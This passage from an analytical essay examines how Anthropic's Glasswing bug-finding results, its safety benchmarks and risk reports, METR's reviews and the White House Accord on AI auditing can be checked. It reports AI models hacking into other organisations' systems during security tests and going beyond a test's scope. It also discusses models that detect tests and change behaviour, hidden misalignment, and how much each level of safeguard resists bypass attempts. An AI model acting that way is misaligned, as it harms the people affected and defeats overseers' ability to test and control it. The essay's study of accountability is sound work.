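The 629 figure is probably the better estimate of how many flaws maintainers have patched, since it covers all the patches Anthropic knows of. But outsiders can examine the 217 figure more easily, so a cautious judge might give both and explain the difference.

### Whether maintainers needed the reports

Anthropic also gives a "true positive rate" of 94.2 per cent, but this covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed, about 17 per cent of the total. A flaw counts as a true positive even if someone had already reported it, or if the maintainers do not plan to fix it because, for example, an attacker could not normally reach the affected code. A high rate therefore means that most of the bugs the model reports are real, but maintainers may still find many of the reports useless. Anthropic itself describes the number of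 patches as a more reliable measure of impact.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, have had poor results. In May their lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described five supposedly confirmed findings from Mythos. Three were false alarms, one was a bug with no security consequences, and one was a real flaw of low severity. In November, Stenberg gave results for 34 of a later batch of 45 reports. The maintainers had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, about three-quarters of those they had decided on. They had confirmed six as low severity, and nine were undecided.

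Other evidence is much more favourable. In *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026), Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, calls Anthropic's reports as good as those from people and sometimes better. The article also describes a test in which professional security testers checked 97 high and critical findings from 48 projects. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure and 11 were real but duplicates, and they rejected one. Anthropic reported these results, and the test didn't cover less severe findings. The curl figures come from a maintainer but cover only one project. Neither rate should be applied to all 37,966 findings.

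Severity ratings matter too, because maintainers use them to decide what to fix first. Garrity compared the model's and the maintainers' ratings of the same ledger entries. The model put 91.5 per cent of them in the top two categories, while the maintainers put 51.3 per cent there. If those entries are typical, an announcement of "thousands of critical and high-severity flaws" based on the model's ratings could report nearly twice as many as the maintainers' ratings would support.

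### Choosing a fix rate

Supporters and critics of Glasswing can quote accurate fix rates that differ by more than a factor of 20, depending on which flaws they include in the denominator and which count of fixes they use as the numerator.

| Calculation | Rate | What the denominator includes |
|---|---|---|
| 75 of 530 (May) | 14% | Flaws rated high or critical that Anthropic had reported to maintainers |
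| 97 of 1,596 (May) | 6% | All flaws reported to maintainers |
| 629 of 5,087 (November) | 12% | All flaws reported to maintainers, minus duplicates and some withdrawals |
| 217 of 7,349 (November) | 3% | All ledger entries, including duplicates, withdrawals and flaws not yet reported |
| 217 of 37,966 (November) | 0.6% | Every candidate, most of which nobody has reviewed |

Of these figures, 12 per cent is the best measure of what happens once maintainers know about a flaw. The 0.6 per cent figure is a poor measure of whether reports lead to repairs because it counts flaws that maintainers haven't been told about and so can't fix. It is more useful as a warning against quoting the 37,966 as an achievement. The 3 per cent figure has a similar problem, since more than a quarter of its denominator consists of duplicates and withdrawn entries.

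Even that rate mixes old reports with new ones. A maintainer who received a report on 30 October had hardly any time to fix the flaw by 2 November, so the rate falls whenever Anthropic speeds up its reporting. A better measure would follow one batch of reports over time. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May, but its totals do not show how many of those had patches by November. The share could be at most 39 per cent, and only if all 629 patches belonged to that batch, which is very unlikely.

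Most of the flaws Anthropic had reported by May were therefore probably still open more than five months later. In May, Anthropic could fairly say that it was early in the 90 days its policy normally allows before publishing a flaw, and that it expected many more patches soon. That no longer explains why flaws in the first batch remain open. The true share of flaws patched could be above 39 per cent if Anthropic later removed many of the May reports as duplicates, or missed patches that maintainers released quietly. Many of the open flaws may also be minor, because the model had rated only 175 of the 1,129 unchecked reports as high or critical.

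Anthropic also said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average can presumably include only flaws that already have a patch. If maintainers fix the easy flaws in two weeks and leave the rest for a year, the average will stay at about two weeks for most of that year.

Comparisons between programmes need the same care. Cornelißen's scanner has produced 120 findings in 15 projects, all of them reported, and maintainers have fixed 80 per cent, compared with Glasswing's 12 per cent at the same stage. However, Cornelißen's programme is much smaller and its results are self-reported, and a few receptive projects could account for the difference. Total flaws found would mostly reflect how long each company had run its models. Comparing Glasswing with a similar programme at OpenAI or Google would therefore require figures for reported flaws of the same severity and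 age, from projects with similar resources.

### Repairs that the ledger leaves out

The ledger covers only open-source findings, which makes it a poor measure of Glasswing as a whole. Anthropic reported in May that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than Anthropic had marked as fixed in the ledger by November. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Palo Alto Networks put out a release with more than five times its usual number of patches.

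The largest figure came in October, when Anthropic announced that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams*, 2026). It said its open-source scans had found another 5,500. More than 33,000 of all these flaws were rated high or critical. The partners' figure came from a survey that only some of them answered, and Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher.

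That extrapolation is uncertain because partners who had found many flaws may have been more willing to answer the survey than those who had found few. More importantly, 129,000 is still a count of flaws found. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that fewer than half of the surveyed partners disclosed how many they had patched. The fix rate is probably higher than in open source, because partners own the code and employ people to repair it, but the public cannot yet calculate it. Anthropic would answer its critics better by asking every partner how many flaws it had confirmed and fixed than by publishing another total of flaws found.

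Anthropic also expects to miss a few open-source repairs. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic then relies on Claude to search for the patch.

Garrity's separate count of CVEs, which are entries in the standard public catalogue of known software flaws, includes some of what the ledger omits. Garrity searched the catalogue, security advisories and changes to the Linux operating system and found 442 CVEs attributable to Anthropic, twice the number of ledger entries marked fixed. That was about 0.5 per cent of all CVEs published in 2026, which Garrity considers unimpressive. The percentage means little by itself, because the catalogue gives one entry each to a flaw that could expose millions of servers and a flaw in a program hardly anyone runs. Some fixed flaws never get a CVE, and a CVE does not prove that users have installed the fix.

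### Where the work gets stuck

Anthropic attributes the low number of patches mainly to overloaded maintainers. Many are volunteers who were already dealing with large numbers of worthless AI-generated reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. This explanation is plausible, and curl's experience supports it. According to Cornelißen, since 26 October curl's maintainers have required people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, because they could no longer cope with the number of private reports from all sources.

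Fixes come faster when the code's owner is responsible for the repair. Anthropic said that companies using Claude Security, a commercial scanning tool, had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and it attributed the speed largely to these companies fixing their own code. Similarly, self-regulation in the chemical industry seems to have worked better on accidents, which hurt the firms themselves, than on pollution.

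But maintainers are only part of the bottleneck. As of November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, of which 1,862 had gone to maintainers through the reviewed route. Some of the other 4,147 were duplicates or already reported, but Anthropic acknowledges that many were real flaws it had not passed on for lack of capacity. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as limited by its own human capacity to validate findings. Anthropic could ease that limit by paying for more reviewers, whereas volunteer maintainers' free time is harder to buy.

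Anthropic has since changed what it offers. In May it announced a partnership with Alpha-Omega, a project that helps maintainers sort and process bug reports. In June it said it would steadily shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them and fixing and deploying patches. In August it set up a $35 million fund to help open-source developers fix flaws, as ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reported. The fund consists of Claude credits, which will help if a maintainer mainly needs a first draft of a patch, but much less if the project needs another person to read the drafts and take responsibility for them.

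In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends the model's findings to maintainers without human review. This removes the delay on Anthropic's side by leaving the checking to maintainers, whom Anthropic had described in May as overloaded. They have some protection, since projects have to apply and can pause the reports, and an unreviewed finding does not start the 90-day countdown to publication. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) states that the service is for projects that already keep up with their most serious reports. Still, the service will almost certainly increase the number of reports, possibly without increasing the number of fixes. The figures to watch are how many fixes participating projects release each month before and after joining, and how many hours they spend on reports that come to nothing.

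Better preparation may save some of those hours. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* reports that scans cost about a fifth less when they began from a reviewed threat model, a document stating what a program is meant to defend against. Maintainers also had fewer irrelevant findings to read. Apache took part in Glasswing, so this is a participant's own account, but the saving is specific and other projects could test it.

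### What would have been found anyway

A patch counts as a safety contribution only to the extent that it arrived earlier than it would have without Glasswing. In September, Garrity counted 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so Glasswing contributed nothing in those cases. This is a minimum count of the flaws that others would have found, because it leaves out any that someone else would have found a month or two later. VulnCheck expected that other researchers using AI would find and report many of the same flaws while Anthropic worked through its backlog.

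The direct way to estimate how many of the flaws would have been found without Mythos Preview is to run other models on the unpatched version of the same software. These models should get the whole program, the same budget and no hints, because recognising a flaw in the 50 lines that contain it is far easier than finding it among millions of lines. The testers should count false alarms as well as real flaws. If a cheap public model finds most of the flaws, Mythos Preview itself added little, although the money and organisation behind Glasswing may still have mattered.

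The Firefox results come closest to such a comparison. Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws in version 150 with Mythos Preview as it had in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier public model. This suggests that the restricted model is much better at finding flaws. But Mozilla examined different versions of the browser, and may have searched harder or used better tools the second time. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better at this work than other models.

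Any advantage from Glasswing is likely to be temporary. According to Anthropic, the best models' success rate on CyberGym, an academic test of finding flaws, rose from under 20 per cent at the start of 2025 to over 85 per cent in 2026. Anthropic also predicted in May that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview. If so, Glasswing mostly brought discoveries forward by some months. Those months could be very valuable, but only if maintainers patch the flaws before attackers can use similar models to find them.

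A patch can temporarily increase risk, because attackers can study it to find the flaw and then attack people who have not installed it. Anthropic acknowledges that there are new risks while AI finds flaws quickly and people patch them slowly. A full account of Glasswing's effect would subtract any attacks its disclosures made possible.

### Why so few exploited flaws prove little

Garrity found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 CVEs attributable to Anthropic. One was in Ghost, a publishing system, and the other in Rejetto HTTP File Server. Garrity takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But a defender of Glasswing could cite the same number as a success, since the project's purpose was to have flaws fixed before attackers used them.

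The number is also less unusual than it looks. Todd reports that in the first half of 2026, VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3 per cent, about the same rate as for flaws in general. At that rate, we would expect about six of Anthropic's 442 flaws to have been exploited, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about 7 per cent of the time. Many of Anthropic's CVEs are also recent, so attackers have had less time to use them. This evidence gives little reason to think that Anthropic's CVEs are less dangerous than others, and no reason to think that they are more dangerous.

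Security companies that monitor attacks could compare what happened on patched and unpatched computers for the most widely used programs. If attackers ignored the unpatched computers too, the flaw was probably unimportant or too hard to use. If they broke into unpatched computers but failed on patched ones, the patch worked. Until someone makes this comparison, exploitation rates are weak evidence for either side.

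Todd also quotes practitioners who warn against reading too much into such counts. Attackers choose flaws that they can reach and profit from, so a serious flaw may go unused because there is an easier way in. Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, argues that a flaw can be worth fixing before anyone attacks it, but that a large number of CVEs doesn't prove value either. She gives more weight to how exposed the affected system is than to the count.

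### Safety benchmarks that mostly measure capability

Safety research has a similar problem. Labs often present its results as scores on benchmarks, standard tests for comparing models, but some of those scores rise as models become more capable, even without safety work.

In the 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues tested how common this was. They combined each model's results on ordinary capability tests into one score, then measured how closely its results on various safety benchmarks followed that score. Many followed it closely. For example, more capable models did better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. On some other measures, such as how much a model knows that would help someone build a weapon, more capable models were less safe.

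This is why they advise claiming only the improvement that capability gains don't explain. Suppose that among earlier models, a 10-point rise in capability usually went with a 7-point rise on a truthfulness test (these numbers are invented). If a lab's new model gains 10 points in capability and 8 in truthfulness, the lab can credit its safety work with about one point. Users still benefit from all eight points, whatever produced them. But a lab that attributes all eight to its safety research is also counting the effect of its capability research.

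The models that Ren and colleagues tested are now old, and the relationship between any given benchmark and capability may have changed. Labs would need to recalculate it with current models, which would take little work because they already have both sets of scores.

A benchmark can pass this check and still overstate how safe a model is in use. A later paper with a similar title, *Safety Washing*, uses the term for this overestimate. It distinguishes tests that are designed in a way that doesn't reflect real behaviour from tests that fall short only because conditions after release differ from those tested. Adding more varied questions may help with the second problem, but it won't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. The paper describes five ways in which benchmarks overstate safety and turns them into an audit checklist, the Safety Washing Index. The checklist could identify weak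 tests, but a good score on it would be even less direct evidence of reduced harm than a good benchmark score.

### Outcome metrics for frameworks and information sharing

Catastrophes are too rare to count, so the practical way to judge a safety framework is to measure something that has to go wrong before a catastrophe can happen. If the framework promises safeguards against misuse, one possible measure is how much a determined user can accomplish with the safeguards on.

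Anthropic published figures of this kind in October, when it merged Glasswing into a wider programme that gives vetted security workers access with fewer restrictions. It tested Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, which measures performance on multi-step cyberattacks. The ordinary safeguards blocked every attempt at the first prompt. The safeguards at the lowest level of special access stopped 46 of 50 attempts. Those at the next level, meant for authorised attack testing, stopped none, and the model completed 34 of 50, the same as with no safeguards.

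These results are more informative than a statement that Anthropic has robust safeguards, because they show how much protection each level provides. They are still limited by the number and skill of the attempts. If the ordinary safeguards also faced 50 attempts, a perfect record would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6 per cent. A real attacker would also rephrase a blocked request and try again, so a better measure would be how many hours skilled outsiders need to get through, and whether that number rises from one model to the next.

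The following metrics are suggestions, and each one can mislead.

| Initiative | Activity metric | Closer to an outcome | How a good result can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | Flaws found | Share of each month's reported flaws fixed within 90 days, and share of users who install the fix | The lab reports only flaws that are easy to fix |
| Safety framework | Evaluations run | Hours that skilled outsiders need to defeat the safeguards, and days of internal use before testing ends | The testers are weaker than real attackers |
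| Information sharing | Warnings sent | Share of reported attacks that still work at other labs a month later | Members share only attacks that are easy to block |
| Safety research | Papers published and benchmark scores | Improvement beyond what capability gains predict, confirmed by fewer failures in use | Users report fewer of the failures that occur |

One possible measure is how often a framework's tests changed a lab's decision. If a lab can name a release it altered because of a test, that is good evidence that the test matters. A count of zero is harder to interpret, because the models may all have been safe enough or managers may have ignored the results. A judge would need to compare the test results with the decisions to tell which.

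Information sharing between labs can be measured even though it happens in private. When one lab warns the others about a new way to bypass its safeguards, each recipient could record whether it already knew of the attack, whether the attack worked on its own models, and when it blocked it. An industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum could publish the combined figures without describing any attack. If recipients already knew about most of the attacks, the scheme is adding little, however many warnings the labs send.

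Attacks usually stop working eventually even if nobody shares them, so the forum would also need a comparison. Members could withhold a small random sample of minor attacks from the first round of warnings and share them a few weeks later. If the labs blocked the attacks shared immediately in four days and the withheld ones in thirty, sharing would have cut exposure by about 26 days per attack. Delaying warnings about dangerous attacks would be irresponsible, so members could instead compare how long those took to fix before and after the scheme began, as long as somebody had recorded the earlier times.

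## Finding out who can check the claims

Most of the numbers in the argument over Glasswing come from Anthropic, including the ones its critics use. Garrity could challenge the company's account only because Anthropic publishes a ledger. A verifier needs access to the evidence and must not depend on the lab for the answer. Few people who comment on AI labs meet both conditions, and those who do differ greatly in what they may see and publish.

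### From a lab's word to a regulator's powers

The table runs from the weakest kind of check to the strongest.

| Who supports the claim | False claims this would catch | False claims that could survive |
|---|---|---|
| The lab, in a statement | Claims that contradict public facts or the lab's earlier statements | Almost anything about what happens inside the company |
| The lab, with published data | Bad arithmetic, exaggerated summaries and results that nobody can reproduce | A flattering selection of data |
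| Reviewers the lab invites | Weak reasoning, and public wording that doesn't match internal documents | Anything missing from the documents the lab provides |
| Independent auditors with full access | Missing records, and safeguards that exist only on paper | Problems outside the agreed scope |
| A regulator with legal powers | Claims that depend on withholding evidence, since it can demand the files | Problems that its staff lack the skill to recognise |

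Sometimes the only source is the lab itself. Anthropic's models have filters meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that these filters had not covered its contractors' chats for eleven months. Outsiders testing the public product would have found the filters working. An admission is more believable than a boast because it embarrasses the company, but readers cannot tell what else the company has not admitted.

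A lab can also make a false statement in good faith. On 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic described three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed some transcripts, which the company found in August while assembling material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. Anthropic found the fourth incident itself, but it might not have done so if nobody outside had asked for the records.

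Outsiders can also run their own tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview. It gave the model internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute published these results in August, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October. The institute has no legal power over labs, so it is closer to an invited reviewer than a regulator.

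*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes accountability as requiring information about a company's conduct, a body to which the company must justify that conduct, and consequences if the justification fails. The US Food and Drug Administration provides all three for medical devices that use AI, because it can order recalls and withdraw a product's authorisation. The paper rates this arrangement strong, though its ratings are one analyst's judgement. It argues that the same powers would probably not be enough for frontier models, since recent ones can detect a test and change their behaviour, so an inspector could have every file and still not know how a model behaves when it doesn't detect a test.

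Access is also of limited use if auditors examine the wrong thing, as the chemical industry's auditors did when they certified management systems instead of results.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The most informative outside check on a lab's safety claims so far concerns a risk report, in which a lab assesses the overall risk from its models and gives its reasons for proceeding. Anthropic published one in August 2026, covering the period to 15 July. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low".

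Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that estimate for METR. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one, and did not have free access to the company's systems. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed it, but did neither. METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's pre-publication check.

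Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case with eight claims, most of them about capability, alignment or safeguards. The capability claim is that the models are unlikely to be good enough at acting harmfully without being noticed. The claims about alignment are that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, given how Anthropic trained and tested the models. If a model did misbehave, according to the claims about safeguards, measures such as monitoring would probably limit the damage. Anthropic is noticeably less confident in some claims than in others, and rates mitigation only "somewhat likely" for a model whose hidden misalignment affects all its behaviour.

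METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

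A company could fairly summarise this review as "METR agrees that the risk is low", and a critic as "METR finds Anthropic's case inadequate", because a reviewer can accept a conclusion but reject the argument for it. That distinction matters most for the next model. In the invented example below, a lab and its reviewer multiply three probabilities to estimate the risk.

| | Lab | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
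| Chance that the model is seriously misaligned | 5% | 30% |
| Chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it | 1% | 1% |
| Chance that the safeguards fail | 20% | 70% |
| Overall risk | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| Overall risk if the next model raises the second row to 50% | 0.5% | 10.5% |

The lab and the reviewer might both call today's risk low. Once the model becomes capable enough, their risk estimates differ by ten percentage points, even though the lab's alignment work and monitoring haven't changed. An endorsement that depends on the model's limited capability therefore no longer holds as models improve, while one that depended on good safeguards might last longer.

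It is also becoming harder to show that a model's capabilities are limited. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release. METR had access only through Anthropic's programming interface, plus a little extra information from the company. The tasks were too easy to show the limits of the model's abilities. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it relied partly on past trends and on what Anthropic had told it. The August report acknowledges that Anthropic's models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, and that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

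METR had reached similarly mixed conclusions before. In a February report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* accepted that conclusion but not that the report adequately supported it. In a March review of a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also found the reasoning weak in places and doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough. The first review in the series, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), had also agreed that the risk was low. Someone who recorded only METR's conclusions would see a year of agreement and miss the recurring criticism.

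### When the evidence stays secret

METR got much better access for its next project, which studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave it test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and time with researchers. METR still worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

The access exposed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic stated in the public version that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly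 two" would have been more informative. The public wording was defensible, but it concealed how close Anthropic's estimate was to two.

That mattered because Anthropic has an early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. An outsider with only the public report would have had little basis for that conclusion.

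By October 2026, most of the METR team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. The public cannot check this estimate properly because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing the redactions and, where it can, lists the kinds of evidence that are missing. Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

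Anthropic may have a good reason for withholding details, since a recipe for faster AI research would be valuable to competitors and possibly dangerous in public. But a company with something to hide could give the same reason, and readers can't tell the difference. METR's description of the gaps helps because readers know which conclusions they are taking on trust. A review with no such description deserves less weight, since readers can't tell whether the lab removed a client's name or the main objection.

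### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

Reviewers who depend on a lab may soften their findings without lying. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators need independence as well as expertise, and should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Its own arrangements do not fully meet this standard, because it pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Stanciuc points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic itself considers pooled or government funding better.

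Companies also pay the auditors of their financial accounts, so payment by the subject does not make an audit worthless. But financial auditors work to standards set by others, and can lose their licences or be sued if they ignore them. AI auditors have no agreed standards yet, so a lab can more easily get a favourable opinion by choosing an accommodating firm.

An unpaid reviewer may still want to be invited back. In August, METR published an investigation into an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that the investigators took no payment, spent six days on OpenAI's premises and examined about 1,300 transcripts. They had agreed with OpenAI in advance on seven questions to answer. An agreed list is sensible for a short investigation, but it gives the company influence over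 which questions are left out.

Anthropic also chose its evaluators, including METR. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the critic SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is understaffed, that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, and that METR has close personal ties to the people it reviews. METR has disclosed strong social ties between some of its staff and lab employees, and it works in a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges adds that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw. People also move between labs and evaluators. Benton (2026) left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, arguing in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety.

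Some overlap is hard to avoid while so few people understand frontier models, and Benton's knowledge of Anthropic could help METR ask better questions. METR's conduct also counts in its favour. In May it rejected the argument of Anthropic's February report, and by October Anthropic had expanded METR's access, so criticism has not so far led Anthropic to exclude it. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time. Having somebody other than management commission reviews would be a partial remedy. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's governance trust had the power to request an external review of the August report but had not done so.

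Control over publication differs sharply between METR's recent projects.

| METR project | What METR could examine | What the lab could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment estimate, October 2026 | The internal risk report | Any part, or the whole review; it removed nothing |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed, November 2026 | Internal data, scores for unreleased models, and interviews | Any non-public information; it removed most of the best evidence |
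| Investigation of OpenAI's agents, August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts, on OpenAI's premises | Text it chose to redact; METR lost nothing important to its conclusions |
| Embedded team at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Internal tools, with company laptops and office space | Information in narrow categories set in advance |

A lab's power to veto publication makes the public record less reliable even if the lab never uses it, because readers cannot know whether an unfavourable review was withheld. The terms for the embedded team remove this problem. Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that six METR researchers will have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic has given up the right to block publication. Anthropic can still require METR to cut customers' data, legally privileged material or details of how its models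 work, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified. If Anthropic keeps to these terms, they are the best any lab has offered an outside reviewer, though "details of how its models work" could cover a lot.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that every frontier company host such a team to verify its safety practices and report incidents. He compares this to banking, where supervisors work permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison omits that bank supervisors work for a government agency, which the bank cannot dismiss. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes four assurance levels, from an audit of one system over a limited period to continuous verification that could withstand deliberate deception by the company. These levels would distinguish a brief review from a year of unrestricted inspection, both of which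 a lab can now call an "audit".

Several companies could go further without a new law by paying into a common fund and letting an outside panel assign auditors to each of them for fixed terms. An auditor would then have no particular client to please. It would still need access that a lab could not withdraw during the audit. A contract could partly guarantee that access, and a statute could do so more reliably.

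### The White House Accord

The Accord that six companies signed on 29 September 2026 is the largest attempt so far to make outside checking normal. Its text takes up one page, with the signatures on another. It sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models, which Mascellino summarises:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and aim to stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
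- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The structure closely resembles the one public companies use for their accounts. The reference to hacking was topical because Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all recently disclosed incidents in which models reached outside their test environments. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

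The September text contained no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The White House published them on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments. The right-hand column below contains suggested checks for after each date has passed. SpaceX now replaces xAI, which it owns.

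| Deadline | Commitment | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Who leads it, to whom that person reports, and whether the team can delay a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, other business with the company, scope, access and right to publish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Named controls with dates, specific enough that a missing one would be obvious |
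| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | A published text, and any existing model or practice that fails to meet it |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for a first compliance review by a committee of independent directors | Whether it met, which members have ties to management, and what it told the company to change |

The Accord sets no penalty for missing a deadline, and the last commitment is only to "aim" to hold a meeting. A company could comply by signing a contract with an auditor on 31 December, before the auditor had examined anything, because the Accord sets no date for the audit itself. The first useful evidence will therefore come later in 2027, when it becomes clear whether an auditor has published findings. Anyone who wants to judge the Accord should save the companies' announcements now and ask each company when its auditor will report and to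 whom.

Labs' freedom to choose what an audit covers, which Wheeler criticises, could matter a great deal. For example, a lab might ask its auditor to examine the filters on its public chatbot but not the models its staff use internally. The audit could then be rigorous and its findings favourable, yet it could still miss the greatest risk.

In *Schellman CEO*, a Fortune opinion piece, Desai (2026) adds that the Accord doesn't define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could honour the same commitment with assessments of very different quality, and an assessor might even review controls it had helped design. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of commercial relationships, published methods and independent review of the assessors' work, with accreditation where appropriate.

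Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses. Rules like those Desai recommends would probably bring Schellman business. Readers can easily confirm the complaint about missing definitions from the Accord's text, so Desai's interest does little to weaken it. The case for accreditation needs more caution. The chemical industry's auditors were accredited too, and accreditation can show that assessors follow a standard without showing that the standard measures anything important.

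The Accord's defenders can reply that no federal law requires any of this, and that the companies settled on dates little more than two months after signing. Writing detailed rules for auditors now might entrench methods that nobody has tried on frontier models. A year of varied audits would give legislators examples to copy or avoid, and the signatories have accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The board committee may also matter more than its description suggests, because directors who have received an auditor's written warning will find it hard to claim after an accident that nobody told them.

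The Accord may have changed little at Anthropic. The company's 15 October announcement of the embedded METR team cites the Accord, but it also cites a promise of stronger outside assessment that Amodei had made earlier in September, before anyone signed. The Accord's effect should be easier to see at companies with less history of outside review. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already taken part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside the companies, but Nvidia and xAI had not. If either gives an auditor serious access in 2027, that would be good evidence that the Accord had an effect.

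### What the state laws make checkable

Three state laws require some of what the Accord leaves voluntary. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. The law forbids materially false statements about these risks, so a misleading claim about safety can now be illegal.

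New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the state has already opened a register for them (*New York RAISE Act*, The Paypers, 2026). They will have to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

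| Law | What the public can check | What only officials or auditors can check |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, from January 2026 | Whether a lab has a framework, and what it published about risks and outside evaluators when it released a model | Whether it reported incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Whether a lab has published its framework | Whether it reported incidents within 72 hours |
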